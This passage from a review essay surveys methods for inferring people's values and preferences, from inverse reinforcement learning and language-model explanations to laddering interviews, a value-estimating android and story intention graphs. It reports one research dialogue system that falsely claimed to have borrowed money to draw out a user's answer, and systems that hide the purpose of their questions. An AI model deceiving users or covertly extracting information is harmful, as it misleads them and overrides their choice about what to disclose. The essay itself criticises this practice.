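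The model considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, impatience, tendency to make mistakes, and whether they foresee their own temptations. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which of them would probably have acted as the observed person did. Evans and colleagues tested it on simulated walks through a small town. In one test, a person eats at a donut shop twice and once takes a long detour to a vegetarian cafe instead of a shorter route past a donut shop. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, because the detour could be a way to avoid temptation.

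Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also chose the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement between people and model, but the evidence is weak because the margin includes an even split. Agreement also wouldn't show that either had guessed correctly. In another experiment, people who knew nothing else about the walker wrote their own explanations for a single route. Some thought he had given in to temptation, some thought he didn't know a nearer donut shop was open, and others thought he liked the farther one better. Allowing for errors by the walker can thus increase the number of plausible explanations.

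However, such a model can account only for the errors its designers included. If Ruth skips the gym because she feels watched there, a model that includes only impatience and false beliefs will wrongly attribute her behavior to one of those or to her preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no simple model can fully capture how human preferences relate to behavior. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a very mild error in the assumed relation between preferences and behavior can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

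People also learn to make better choices. Ruth's first month of evening shifts would be a poor guide to what she wants from her evenings, because she would still be working out how to organize them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose choices improve over time. It proves that some methods can recover such a person's preferences under certain mathematical assumptions about how their choices improve, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

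### Regret, emotions and self-told stories

Unlike an observer who only watches people walk through a town, a dialogue system can also use what its users say as evidence. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers whether what people say about themselves could supply the missing assumptions. People who regret their own decision, rather than how things turned out, are in effect describing themselves as partly irrational. If Ruth writes on Wednesday that she should have gone to the gym, an assistant that treats her regret as accurate will conclude that she values health and planned badly.

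However, people can express regret insincerely or out of convention. Ruth might say she should have gone to the gym only because that is what people usually say. Armstrong raises the same problem for human answers in general, since people lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. A developer could train a system on a database of known lies, but people would have to label the lies, and their labels would have the same weaknesses as other human answers.

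Armstrong then asks why people call some behavior biased. In experiments on anchoring, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. He imagines two variations. In one, the seller compliments or insults the buyers, and he bets that compliments would raise their offers. In the other, the buyers also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. He would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. In all three cases, a change in treatment changes the price buyers offer, but the cases differ in whether people think the treatment ought to matter.

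Armstrong traces these judgments to emotions and to people's narratives about themselves and others. In these narratives, people usually attribute a few complex motives, such as shame or honor, to a person and dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks. He proposes that developers choose the emotions and narratives they consider important and train a system to recognize them before letting it interpret people's answers. Such a system might give more weight to Ruth's story about becoming a healthier person than to her habit of sitting down at six.

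That could be a mistake, because half an hour of quiet before the children's dinner may matter to her more than any story she tells about herself, and people sometimes invent reasons for what they did without realizing it. Armstrong's method also leaves the developer to decide which emotions and narratives count. He concedes that narratives are inconsistent and underdefined, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently. He reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether narratives would improve a system's inferences.

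### Explaining a choice with a language model

Researchers can easily skip the mathematics and ask a language model to explain a user's choice. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show a model a conversation and two possible replies, one the user chose and one the user rejected. They ask it for the stable preference that "best explains" the choice, meaning one that reflects the user's character, values or identity. They tell it to return an empty answer if it can't reasonably infer one.

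In the finished system, the model encodes its explanation as a vector instead of text, and the system matches the vector to the nearest entry in a learned list that all users share. It then combines a user's entries with a new conversation to describe what that user will want, and a second model uses the description to predict which of two replies the user will choose. On Prism, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, the second model was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.3% without any information about the user and 50% for guessing. On a smaller dataset called Arena, it was right 66.1% of the time with the description and 64.4% without it, with margins of error of about four points. The inferred preferences helped a little on Prism and perhaps not at all on Arena.

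The prompt makes its own normative assumption, because it asks the model either to explain a choice by what the user is like or to give no explanation. If a user picked the shorter reply because she misread the longer one or was getting off a bus, her choice reflects no stable preference. A model that proposes one anyway treats an accident as part of her character, much as the second pair in Ruth's table treats everything she does as something she wanted.

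Even a careful choice usually has several good explanations. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what to eat tonight and prefers the reply "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The user may want a vegetarian option, or may like enthusiasm or short answers. Balepur and colleagues therefore had no correct answers to grade against. They checked whether a second model, given the first model's description of the user, could tell which reply that user would prefer. By this test, descriptions from the best model were accurate 91% of the time.

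However, Balepur and colleagues also asked for descriptions of people who would prefer the rejected reply, and the best model was almost as good at these as at describing people who would prefer the chosen one, with a gap of six points. This was useful to them because they wanted training data covering many kinds of users. But if an assistant trying to understand Ruth can explain either choice convincingly, it would have produced a convincing explanation whatever she had done, so the explanation's being convincing is little evidence that it is true of her.

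### Predicting how one person reasons

A better test is to predict something new about a person and check it with them. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) did this for 54 people and three policy topics: healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). Participants rated their position on each topic and the importance of various reasons for it. They also said how both would change in hypothetical circumstances, such as if camera footage were kept for only two days. A chatbot then interviewed them, asking 8 to 20 questions.

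Li and colleagues gave language models the interviews and tested them on two tasks. The first was to infer a current belief, such as whether the person thinks more accurate technology would increase support for cameras. The second was to predict the person's position and reasons after the hypothetical change. For this second task, a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. To check how consistent people's own answers were, the researchers repeated the questions after two weeks and analyzed the answers of 13 participants.

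| Source of the prediction | Current beliefs (% correct) | Changed beliefs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves, two weeks apart | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o, using the person's interview on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o, using only demographic information | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 65.8 | 58.2 |
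| Random guessing | 51.9 | 43.1 |

The models came much closer to the human standard when predicting what people believed than when predicting how they would change their minds. GPT-4o's typical error was to expect no change. On healthcare, its accuracy at detecting whether someone's view would shift was only 49%, although its accuracy on the direction of the shift, which Li and colleagues scored separately, was 89%. Longer interviews tended to improve predictions of current beliefs but made almost no difference to predictions of change. An assistant with this fault might expect Ruth to keep refusing evening shifts after her mother offered to babysit.

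The results most relevant to values come from interviews on another topic. A value applies across many situations, so a model that had learned someone's values from an interview about cameras should have been better at predicting their views on zoning. GPT-4o improved very little. When it predicted current beliefs, the other interview helped no more than the person's demographics did, and always giving the most common answer would have worked better. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic instead of grasping how a person reasons. But people may reason differently about cameras and housing, in which case even a model that understood the interviews perfectly would have struggled. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones might do better, and participants may have simplified or rationalized their thinking when they reported it.

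Later work has looked at reasons more closely. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, showed 94 Indian women three sunscreen products and asked them to rate how likely they were to buy each one and explain why. For each written answer, a language model recorded whether each of seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence, counted for the product, against it or not at all. Adding these reasons to information about the woman and the product reduced the average error in predicting her rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 0.86 to 0.63. Some of that improvement may be circular, since the women gave their reasons after rating the product and may have been justifying the rating.

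Pandey and Jajoo then had a model guess the reasons from each woman's profile and the product description. On 30 difficult cases, predictions based on the guessed reasons had an average error of 2.28, compared with 1.28 using the women's real reasons and 1.76 using none. The model tended to repeat the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while a simulated answer could count the natural ingredients in the product's favor. The study is small and covers one product category, but it shows that plausible guesses about someone's reasons can make predictions less accurate than using no reasons.

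Knowing someone's general characteristics doesn't seem to be enough either. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each participant with a model that was given their demographic and personality data and messages from their peers. The models failed to predict how convincing participants found individual comments. By contrast, *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) trains a model to reason about mental states using only group outcomes, and reports that this ability transfers to individuals the model has never seen. But a model could predict people's behavior without getting their reasons right. *What People Almost Did* (2026) proposes testing for this directly by comparing a simulation's stated reasoning with what members of the simulated population would say in the same situation.

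### Reasoning with the user

An assistant could also work through the decision with Ruth instead of trying to reconstruct her reasoning from outside. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes doing this through inquiry dialogue, in which the participants build and test arguments together. It contrasts this with persuasion dialogue, where each side tries to win. In an inquiry, a participant may attack their own argument, and several may each contribute part of a single argument.

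The dialogue uses argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. The scheme for actions has the form "in circumstances *S*, action *A* will achieve goal *G* and so promote value *V*." It comes with sixteen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would damage some other value. In one example, an assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user prefers Miami, and when the assistant asks why, she cites an Amnesty International report on labor practices in Dubai. If the assistant hadn't asked, it might have concluded that she liked Miami's beaches.

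The scheme suits Ruth's problem because it separates beliefs, planning and values, which are mixed together in her behavior. If she says she should cancel her gym membership because she never has time, the assistant can ask whether that is true, which tests a belief. It can ask whether canceling would achieve what she wants, which tests her planning. It can also ask whether anything else she cares about would suffer, which may bring up her health. She might reply that she has time on Saturdays but has only tried going after work.

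Questions meant to uncover a user's values can also change them. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues imagine a user who opposes abortion because she believes all humans have a right to life, but supports the death penalty. When the assistant points out the contradiction, she revises her principle to exclude people who have killed. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider such refinement a benefit, as long as the assistant explores the arguments without pushing her toward a conclusion. But the assistant's choice of question still influences the result, and a different question might have led her to change her mind about the death penalty instead.

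The method also makes the normative assumptions that the user is honest, that her stated reasons are the ones that move her, and that she ought to resolve contradictions. It takes effort too, which may be reasonable for deciding on a job offer but excessive for planning Sunday's dinner. The 2024 paper is a research plan with no user study. It reports that language models of the time confused similar argument schemes and had limited ability to identify which critical question an argument was answering. Today's models are probably better at both. If the assistant still misunderstands why Ruth skips the gym, she can correct it before it acts on the mistake.

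## How can a conversation draw out what someone values?

If an assistant asked a user directly what their values are, the user might make up an answer on the spot. Researchers have therefore tried less direct methods, such as leading up to the question gradually, asking "why" several times, offering a guess for the user to confirm, and presenting scenarios or lists to choose from.

### Leading up to a question

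A question in the middle of a chat can break its flow or annoy the user, as Horiuchi and Higashinaka point out in *Response generation for generating certain questions in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (2021). They built the question-guiding corpus, a collection of conversations in which one speaker had instructions to work set questions, such as "How old are you?", naturally into the talk. Zenimoto used this corpus for his own question-guiding system, training a language model on it and showing GPT-4 hand-picked examples from it.

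Zenimoto wants the system to move on from simple facts to values. It might ask users whether life or work matters more to them, or what they think of a film protagonist's circumstances. If Ruth said the heroine was a fool to give up a steady salary, that would be a clue about how much she values security. He also plans for the system to check whether the user has really answered, ask a follow-up question if not, and ask indirect questions of people who don't want to answer directly.

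The evaluations published since then mostly concern health and everyday life. *質問誘導に基づくアンケート対話システムの開発* ("Development of a questionnaire dialogue system based on question guiding"; Zenimoto, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tests a three-turn version. GPT-4o first moves the conversation slightly closer to the question, then much closer, and then asks the question word for word. Before each reply, it writes down the topics of the conversation and the question, and how to connect them.

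In one conversation, the system had to find out whether a user had ever borrowed money to buy something. When the user talked about trying not to think about work, the system asked whether shopping relieved stress, then whether the user had made any big purchases lately. It then said, falsely, that it had once borrowed money for something it really wanted, and asked whether the user had ever done the same. The user replied that they had bought a car on credit.

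Crowdworkers rated how naturally such questions arose on a scale of 1 to 5. The system averaged 3.46 over 50 conversations, compared with 2.86 for GPT-4o without the examples or the written reasoning. People who had to fit the same questions into a conversation averaged 3.29, not significantly different from the system's score.

*Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (Sato, Baba and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test, with worse results. Models had to find the answer to a yes-or-no question during a chat about something else, such as whether a user who wants to talk about fishing is particular about audio equipment. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the answer in 82% to 92% of chats, but did so without a single abrupt remark in only 12%, 2% and 0%, respectively. Human questioners also managed this in only 12%. Some of the models' questions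 had no link to the conversation, some relied on a far-fetched one, and sometimes a model kept asking when it already had the answer.

Current models are probably smoother, but the human score suggests there is often no natural way to get from fishing to headphones in eight turns. An assistant that regularly talks to Ruth about dinner, work and exercise has an easier task because it can wait until the subject comes up.

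The answers also have to be accurate. Zenimoto and colleagues had their system ask 22 medical questions, such as whether the user ever chokes on tea or soup, and used a language model to match each reply to an option on a questionnaire. When crowdworkers typed their replies, the model's choice matched the one they later made themselves 66% of the time. In a trial in which 11 older women talked to a smart speaker at home for two weeks, agreement fell to 58%, and was only about 60% on questions with two options. Counting near misses on the longer scales raised the overall figures to 79% and 72%. Speech recognition errors and vague replies explain some of the disagreement. Values would probably be harder to infer this way, because a question like whether work matters more than the rest of life has a less definite answer than a question about choking.

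### Asking why

Even a clear answer may stop short of a value, as when Ruth says that she likes cooking. Laddering is an interview technique for getting from a liking to the value behind it. It relies on the means-end chain, a model from consumer research in which people choose things for their consequences, and care about those consequences because of their values. The interviewer starts from a choice and keeps asking why it matters. A ladder for Ruth might go like this:

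| Question | Ruth's answer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What do you like doing on Sundays? | Cooking a big dinner | Liking |
| Why do you like it? | Everyone sits down together | Consequence |
| Why is that important to you? | It's when the children tell me things | Further consequence |
| Why does that matter? | I want them to know I'm there for them | Value |

The interviewer has to judge when to stop asking why. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for laddering interviews with programmers, the interviewer has reached a value when the why-questions come to an "end", although the researchers note that "goal" is sometimes a better word for it. A programmer might run out of answers because she has reached something she values for its own sake, or because she is tired of the questions. She might also make up another reason out of politeness.

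*LadderTeam* (2026) automates the interview with two language models, one that asks the questions and one that silently assesses each question and answer. The system interviews people testing software designs, whose first reaction may be as vague as "Something feels off." Before asking why, the interviewer offers four possible meanings, then keeps the rest of the conversation focused on the one the person chooses. When Ruth says she feels stuck, an assistant could likewise first ask whether she means the work, the pay, the hours or something else.

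### The Osaka android

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Effectiveness of Conversational Robots Capable of Estimating and Modeling User Values*, asked a single why-question about each preference instead of a full ladder of them, then used a language model to infer the value from the reason given. Their system spoke through Geminoid F, a humanlike android at Osaka University, while a human operator controlled when it took its turn.

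The android asked the person for a hobby and the reason for it, then guessed another hobby they might have and asked about that too. It did this twice, collecting four likes or dislikes with reasons. GPT-4 received each one in the form "Because of XX, I like YY" and divided 100% among Schwartz's ten values. For example, it might rate Ruth's liking for cooking as 60% benevolence, 25% hedonism and 15% tradition.

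Four preferences reveal little about a person, but Sakamoto and colleagues thought that asking about many more would burden users. Instead, they had GPT-4 extend the list to 30 by suggesting other things such a person would like or dislike, with reasons. At least 26 of the 30 preferences in each user model, and the reasons for them, were therefore GPT-4's guesses. If GPT-4 misunderstood one of the four real answers, it could repeat the misunderstanding in many of the others.

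A clustering algorithm called the infinite relational model then grouped the preferences by the values behind them, and the values by the preferences they went with. It did not require the number of groups to be set in advance. If Ruth's outdoor hobbies scored high on stimulation and her domestic ones on benevolence, the two sets of hobbies would probably end up in separate groups.

The android ended the conversation with three guesses. It first named the value with the highest average across all the preferences, then the value that varied most between groups of preferences. If the groups matched one of the four broader categories into which Schwartz sorts the ten values, it named that category too. It used everyday wording, such as "the happiness of those around" for benevolence, and phrased its guesses as opinions or questions ("Am I right?") that the person could reject.

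Thirty-five people with an average age of 21 each had three conversations with the android, in varying order. It used its estimates in one, named values at random in another, and talked only about hobbies in the third. The random version was a check on the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a description of themselves that would fit almost anyone.

Participants agreed with 78% of the estimated values and 61% of the random ones. Sakamoto and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. If the difference is real, the estimates contained some information about the participants, but most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Most people care about each of Schwartz's values to some extent, so a polite person can accept nearly any of them.

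The published sample conversation shows how easily this can happen. A participant said they didn't like dancing because they weren't good at physical activity. The android concluded that they valued thinking and acting independently, and they agreed. They also agreed when it suggested excitement and challenges. It then suggested conservation, and the participant replied, "More or less, yes," even though Schwartz's circle of values places conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition, opposite independence and excitement.

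The android's phrasing may have encouraged participants to agree. It quoted something the participant had said and introduced its conclusion with "Hence", but the conclusion came from an average over 30 preferences, most of which the participant had never mentioned. Participants were therefore judging the conclusion alongside a reason that wasn't its real basis.

Sakamoto and colleagues also asked participants to rate the 30 preferences and the ten values directly. GPT-4 got 64% of the likes and dislikes right, where guessing would give 50%. For the values, the researchers converted each participant's ratings into shares of the total and compared them with the system's percentages. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error, was 0.085.

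They give no baseline for this figure, but the average share of ten values is only 0.10. If someone rated five values 6 out of 7 and the other five 3 out of 7, a system that gave all ten an equal share would have an error of 0.033. The android's percentages may have been less accurate than assuming that everyone values all ten equally. One likely reason is that GPT-4 gave most of its 100% to a few values, whereas people tend to rate many values fairly high. Its ranking of the values could still have been informative.

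Participants reported more new insights into their values after hearing the estimates than after hearing random values or talking only about hobbies (*F*(2, 68) = 14.27, *p* < .01). The type of conversation explained about 30% of the variation in these ratings, after allowing for stable differences between people (partial eta squared ≈ 0.30). On the same measure, it explained about 10% of the variation in how alive the android seemed and 9% in how intelligent it seemed. Ratings of the conversation's quality, the android's likability and the participants' closeness to it did not differ significantly. Insight was measured with a single question, and people may feel that they have learned something about themselves even when it is untrue.

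### Open questions and lists of answers

Unlike the Osaka experiment, *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of asking about a situation like Ruth's Tuesday evenings. Each of the 234 participants told a chatbot about a health goal and three situations in which it might be hard to stick to it. The chatbot then asked about one of these situations using one of three strategies, and summarized the person's reasons at the end. Chen and colleagues call such conversations alignment dialogues, because they are meant to correct the system's model of the user when its support no longer fits that person.

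| Strategy | What the chatbot asked | Completeness of the summary (1–5) | Experience of the dialogue (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | What influenced the choice, why it was important, what feeling it gave, and why | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Focused | Which social aspects, circumstances and personal values contributed | 4.17 | 4.37 |
| Multiple choice | The same as focused, with lists of answers | 3.78 | 4.41 |

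Participants rated the summary as less complete when they had picked from lists, and they reported liking the conversation less when the chatbot kept asking open why-questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that open questions take more time and effort, though they did not measure effort separately. Focused questions rated well on both measures, but all the differences are modest.

Why-questions can also sound like a demand for justification. People in the exploratory dialogues felt less proud of their efforts afterward than people in the focused ones, though they did not report significantly more shame or guilt. Ruth might also feel less proud of her efforts if her assistant asked why she had missed the gym and then kept asking "why" after each answer.

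Neither set of open questions often revealed values. Even when the chatbot asked directly which personal values had contributed, 51% of the answers contained new information, and 30% of those mentioned a value, or about 15% of all answers. "Why is it important to you?" did almost as well, at about 14%. The last "why" in the exploratory dialogue produced new information in 27% of answers and a new value in about 8%. This is some evidence against asking "why" until a value appears, but it isn't a clean test of laddering because the last "why" followed a question about feelings.

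Everyone can pick a value from a list, but the choice may mean little. For example, one participant whose obstacle to going to the gym was being sick selected how often they were in contact with other people as a factor. Open questions also caused misunderstandings. In the exploratory dialogues, about 15% of the answers explained why the person had set the goal rather than why they might not follow it.

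Chen and colleagues suggest combining a list, to focus the conversation, with an open question, to let people explain. They also recommend approaching values gradually. People in their study often moved on to values after talking about obligations, other people or practical consequences, although some of these patterns come from only a few participants. Ruth's assistant could first ask what usually happens on a Tuesday after work, and then what she would miss if she went to the gym. If she said half an hour of quiet before dinner, the assistant would learn something about what she values without asking her to justify herself.

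### Different values in different places

People's priorities can differ between home and work, so in *Memory with Meaning* (Saveur, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) a small robot built separate value profiles with each user for school, home and social life. To keep the dialogues manageable, the study covered only five of Schwartz's values: conformity, achievement, self-direction, benevolence and hedonism.

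The process took three sessions on different days:

1. The robot described two situations for each setting and asked what the user would do. Each of the five possible responses represented a value.
2. It presented two new situations for each setting, with a choice between two responses.
3. It pointed out where the user's values differed between settings, and asked what they would think of someone who had chosen differently.

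Each choice added 1 to the score of the chosen value and 0.25 to related values in the same quarter of Schwartz's circle. Keywords in the user's spoken answers broke ties. According to Saveur's master's thesis, *Contextualised Value Model* (2024), the perspective-taking and Socratic questions in the third session come from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which people examine their own thinking.

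The 54 participants in the analysis scored higher on conformity and lower on self-direction at school than at home or in social life. This supports keeping a separate profile for each setting. However, the robot described different situations in each setting, which could explain some of the variation. For example, a school story about breaking a rule might draw conformist answers from people who aren't especially conformist at school.

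Saveur and colleagues then tested whether people recognized their own value profiles. For 28 participants, the robot had used their real choices in the later sessions, while for the other 26 it had made random claims about what they valued. Everyone saw charts of their real profile next to a fake one in which the researchers had moved the scores to different values. In the first group, 27 of 28 people thought the real profile fit better, compared with 12 of 26 in the second, even though the second group's real profiles also came from their own choices.

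The researchers presume that the robot's random claims influenced the second group. If so, the near-perfect result in the first group is also hard to interpret, because those participants had just heard the robot describe the profile they were about to see and may have recognized that description as well as themselves. Any system that asks users to confirm its estimate has this problem, including the Osaka android. To check its picture of Ruth, her assistant would do better to ask what matters most to her about work before revealing its guess.

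In Saveur's thesis, the robot's use of people's real choices also had no significant effect on their awareness of their values. The Osaka participants did report more insight when the android used its estimates, but they were rating their impression of having learned something.

### Questions with a hidden purpose

Eleven women talked to a smart speaker at home without knowing that it would ask them medical questions. Zenimoto and colleagues told them only in the interviews afterward. *Examining Older Adults' Motivation for Interacting with Health-Monitoring Conversational Systems* (Yoshida, Hori and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial in more detail. The women chatted with AIRIE, a cheerful university student character that remembered what they had said and sent them daily messages. Within two weeks, 10 of the women had answered all 22 questions. One woman remarked that AIRIE brought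 up negative topics in lighthearted conversations, but the others generally did not seem to notice the health questions.

All 11 women enjoyed the conversations, and many used the system more often than the researchers had asked. Chatting may also be less tiring than filling in a questionnaire every few weeks, and people who don't know they're being assessed have less reason to give answers that make them look good. Friends ask indirectly too. Someone who wonders whether Ruth is unhappy at work might start by asking about her boss.

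A friend, however, does not usually match her answers to a scale and store the result. Yoshida and colleagues told participants that research staff might read their conversations, and obtained their consent. They also advised them not to disclose anything they didn't want to share, and to end the session if they disliked a question. The women could therefore decide whether to talk about choking on soup, but not whether to take part in a health assessment, because they didn't know one was going on. That may be acceptable in a short trial with ethical approval and an explanation at the end, but users of a commercial assistant might never get the explanation.

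A system can hide the purpose of its questions more easily when it asks about values than when it asks about health. Anyone can tell that a question about choking concerns their health, but Ruth would think that a question about a film was about the film. Zenimoto proposes indirect questions partly for people who are unwilling to answer direct ones. Some of them may be shy, and a gentler approach could help them say what they want to say. Others have decided not to tell, and a system that gets the answer anyway overrides their decision. The system cannot easily tell from a short or evasive reply which kind of person it is talking to.

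It also matters who receives the answers. Hashimoto, Nakano and colleagues (2024), in *A Career Interview Dialogue System using Large Language Model-based Dynamic Slot Generation*, built a system that interviews nursing staff about their careers and sends a report to their managers. They cite evidence that people disclose more to machines than to other people, and they expect that staff may tell the system things they find difficult to share with a manager. Nurses who know their managers will see the report might welcome an easier way to raise a problem. If they forget or don't realize this, the system exploits their openness.

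Hiding the purpose may not be necessary. Sakamoto and colleagues told their participants that the android was trying to understand and support them, and it stated its guesses to them, but people still talked to it about their hobbies and their reasons. The Nagoya trial had no group that knew about the health questions, so it can't show whether knowing would have changed the answers. When Ruth starts using an assistant, it could explain that it will sometimes ask about what matters to her to give better advice. It could also let her see what it has recorded. It could then ask about a film without announcing the purpose each time. If she told it to stop, it would also have to stop using films for this purpose.

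## What can a system learn about values from the stories people tell?

An assistant may not need to bring up a film, because people tell stories unprompted. Suppose Ruth is planning a holiday meal and mentions that her manager once offered her double pay to work on Christmas Eve. She turned him down because her children had spent the week making decorations, and the colleague who took the shift ate dinner from a vending machine. Ruth could have told many other stories about that job, but she chose this one, explained why she refused, and used the detail about the vending machine to show what she thought of working that night.

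The AI researcher Roger Schank argued in *Tell Me a Story* (1990) that people remember much of what they know as stories and converse largely by telling them. Yoshikawa, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *大規模言語モデルを用いた Story Intention Graphの自動生成の精度改善* ("Improving the automatic generation of story intention graphs with large language models"), cite Schank for the observation that people often express their values through stories. They expect that a dialogue system that understands stories would understand its users better.

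The psychologist Dan McAdams developed a related idea, narrative identity, which is the story a person constructs about their past and imagined future to give their life unity and purpose. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) describes his Life Story Interview, which asks people about the chapters of their life, its key scenes and what they expect to come next. The interviewer learns about people from the themes of their stories instead of asking them to describe their traits. People have to decide what is worth including in these chapters, so their choices should reveal their values. But a programmer would still need a method for inferring values from the stories.

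### From a choice to a ranking of values

In *Understanding narratives with argumentation*, Bex and Bench-Capon treat a story as a series of choices. For each choice, the model builder writes down what the character did, what else the character could have done, and which values each action would promote. Each pairing of an action with a value becomes an argument, such as "I should help the man because this will promote compassion". Arguments for different actions attack each other, and an attack fails only if the character ranks the attacker's value below the value under attack. The model builder can then work out which rankings would justify what the character did.

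Their main example is the parable of the Good Samaritan. A priest and a Levite walk past a wounded traveler, and a Samaritan, whom the parable's audience would have regarded as an enemy, stops to help. In the model, the Samaritan has one reason to help, which is compassion, and several reasons not to. The wounded man might be bait in a robbers' trap (prudence), stopping would interrupt the journey (convenience), and their two peoples have quarreled (revenge). Helping is therefore justified only if

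compassion > prudence, compassion > convenience, compassion > revenge

The parable leaves open how the Samaritan ranks prudence, convenience and revenge among themselves.

Ruth's story supports a similar inference. Working on Christmas Eve would have earned her money and staying home was good for her family, so if nothing else was at stake, she ranked her family above the money that evening. But she may also have been exhausted, or glad of a chance to refuse her manager something. Each possibility adds another value that could explain why she refused to work.

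Bex and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the values are not in the parable. Audiences supply them to make sense of what the characters do, and the original audience knew that robbers set such traps. Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon show how much the audience's role matters in *Arguments as a new perspective on character motive in stories*. They discuss the fable in which an ant refuses to feed a grasshopper who sang all summer. The ant may rank justice above generosity, or may just want to keep the food. They note that justice is the more respectable reason to give, even if one suspects that the real motive is wealth. They also imagine telling the fable among the Ache of South America, for whom working does not make food one's own property. The ant would have no private store to withhold, so the conflict of values would disappear.

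A system that interprets stories this way therefore depends on the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann identified, and it may get them from the wrong culture. Fables and parables are also easy cases, because their tellers shaped them to recommend certain values. Ruth, by contrast, may have mentioned Christmas Eve only to pass the time while the oven heated up.

### The fox and the grapes

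Bex and colleagues built their models by hand. They thought a program could extract the characters and events from short stories, but that finding the values and the actions nobody took would be harder to automate. The story intention graph, a format from computational linguistics that Elson (2012) describes in *DramaBank*, records some of this information. It combines characters' goals and plans with the order of events, their outcomes and their effects on the characters. Elson's collection includes graphs of texts from small fables to epic poetry.

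In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox jumps for some grapes on a high trellis, fails to reach them, and walks away "with an air of dignity and unconcern", saying they are sour. The table shows parts of a graph that OpenAI's o1 model produced from this fable for Yoshikawa and colleagues.

| Part of the graph | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A piece of the original wording | The words about the fox's jump |
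| Event | A statement of what happened | The fox tries to reach the grapes by jumping |
| Interpretation | What the events amount to | The fox tries but fails to get the grapes because they are out of reach |
| Goal | What a character wants | To get the grapes; to preserve his dignity |
| Belief | What a character thinks is true | The grapes are sour |
| Affect | What the events help or harm | The fox's well-being, pride and self-esteem |

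Labeled arrows connect these parts. Some show the order of events, some show that one thing would cause or prevent another, and some show that an event provides for or damages something the character cares about.

The most useful entry for inferring values is the goal of preserving dignity. This goal isn't stated in the fable, so the model had to infer it from how the fox walked away. It resembles face, the value in Schwartz's refined list that concerns public image. If a user kept telling stories in which they protected their dignity, a system would have some reason to think they valued face.

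The fox's belief that the grapes are sour is more doubtful. Readers usually think he is consoling himself, and the fable gave English the phrase "sour grapes" for this. The graph treats his excuse as his opinion. A system that read Ruth's stories this way would record every excuse she made as her real opinion.

### Building the graph automatically

Yoshikawa and colleagues had language models build these graphs in seven steps, each with its own prompt:

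1. Identify the characters who can act, want things and believe things.
2. Divide the text into pieces.
3. Restate the pieces as events and link the events in order.
4. Interpret the events and link the interpretations to them.
5. Group interpretations into the characters' beliefs and goals, with the links these need.
6. Add further links between the parts created so far.
7. Add what the events help or harm, and the links that show which.

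They tested two models, GPT-4o and o1, on 15 of Aesop's fables for which two people had each drawn a graph. A link in one graph counts as matching a link in another if both links are of the same type and connect the same types of part. If one graph has *a* links, the other has *b*, and *m* of them match, the score is

F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

If a person's graph has 40 links, a model's has 30, and 16 match, F1 is 32 ÷ 70, or 0.457. A score of 1 would mean every link matched.

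| Graphs compared | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a person | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt, and a person | 0.409 |
| o1 and a person | 0.422 |
| o1 with worked examples in the prompt, and a person | 0.456 |
| Two people | 0.597 |

The best result is 76% of the score obtained by comparing two people's graphs. Yoshikawa and colleagues call this relatively high, and they introduced the measure to judge the content of the graphs. But the formula compares only types, so a graph in which the fox wanted to sell the grapes would score the same as one in which he wanted to eat them, provided the links had the same arrangement. Some links would match even between graphs of two different fables, because every graph connects events to interpretations, and the study gives no baseline for this. The scores therefore show that o1 can build a graph of roughly the right shape, but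 not whether it identified the right goals, which an assistant would need to know.

Current models would probably score higher. They would also have an advantage with Aesop, because they have presumably read many explanations of the fox's behavior and none of Ruth's.

### Personal stories

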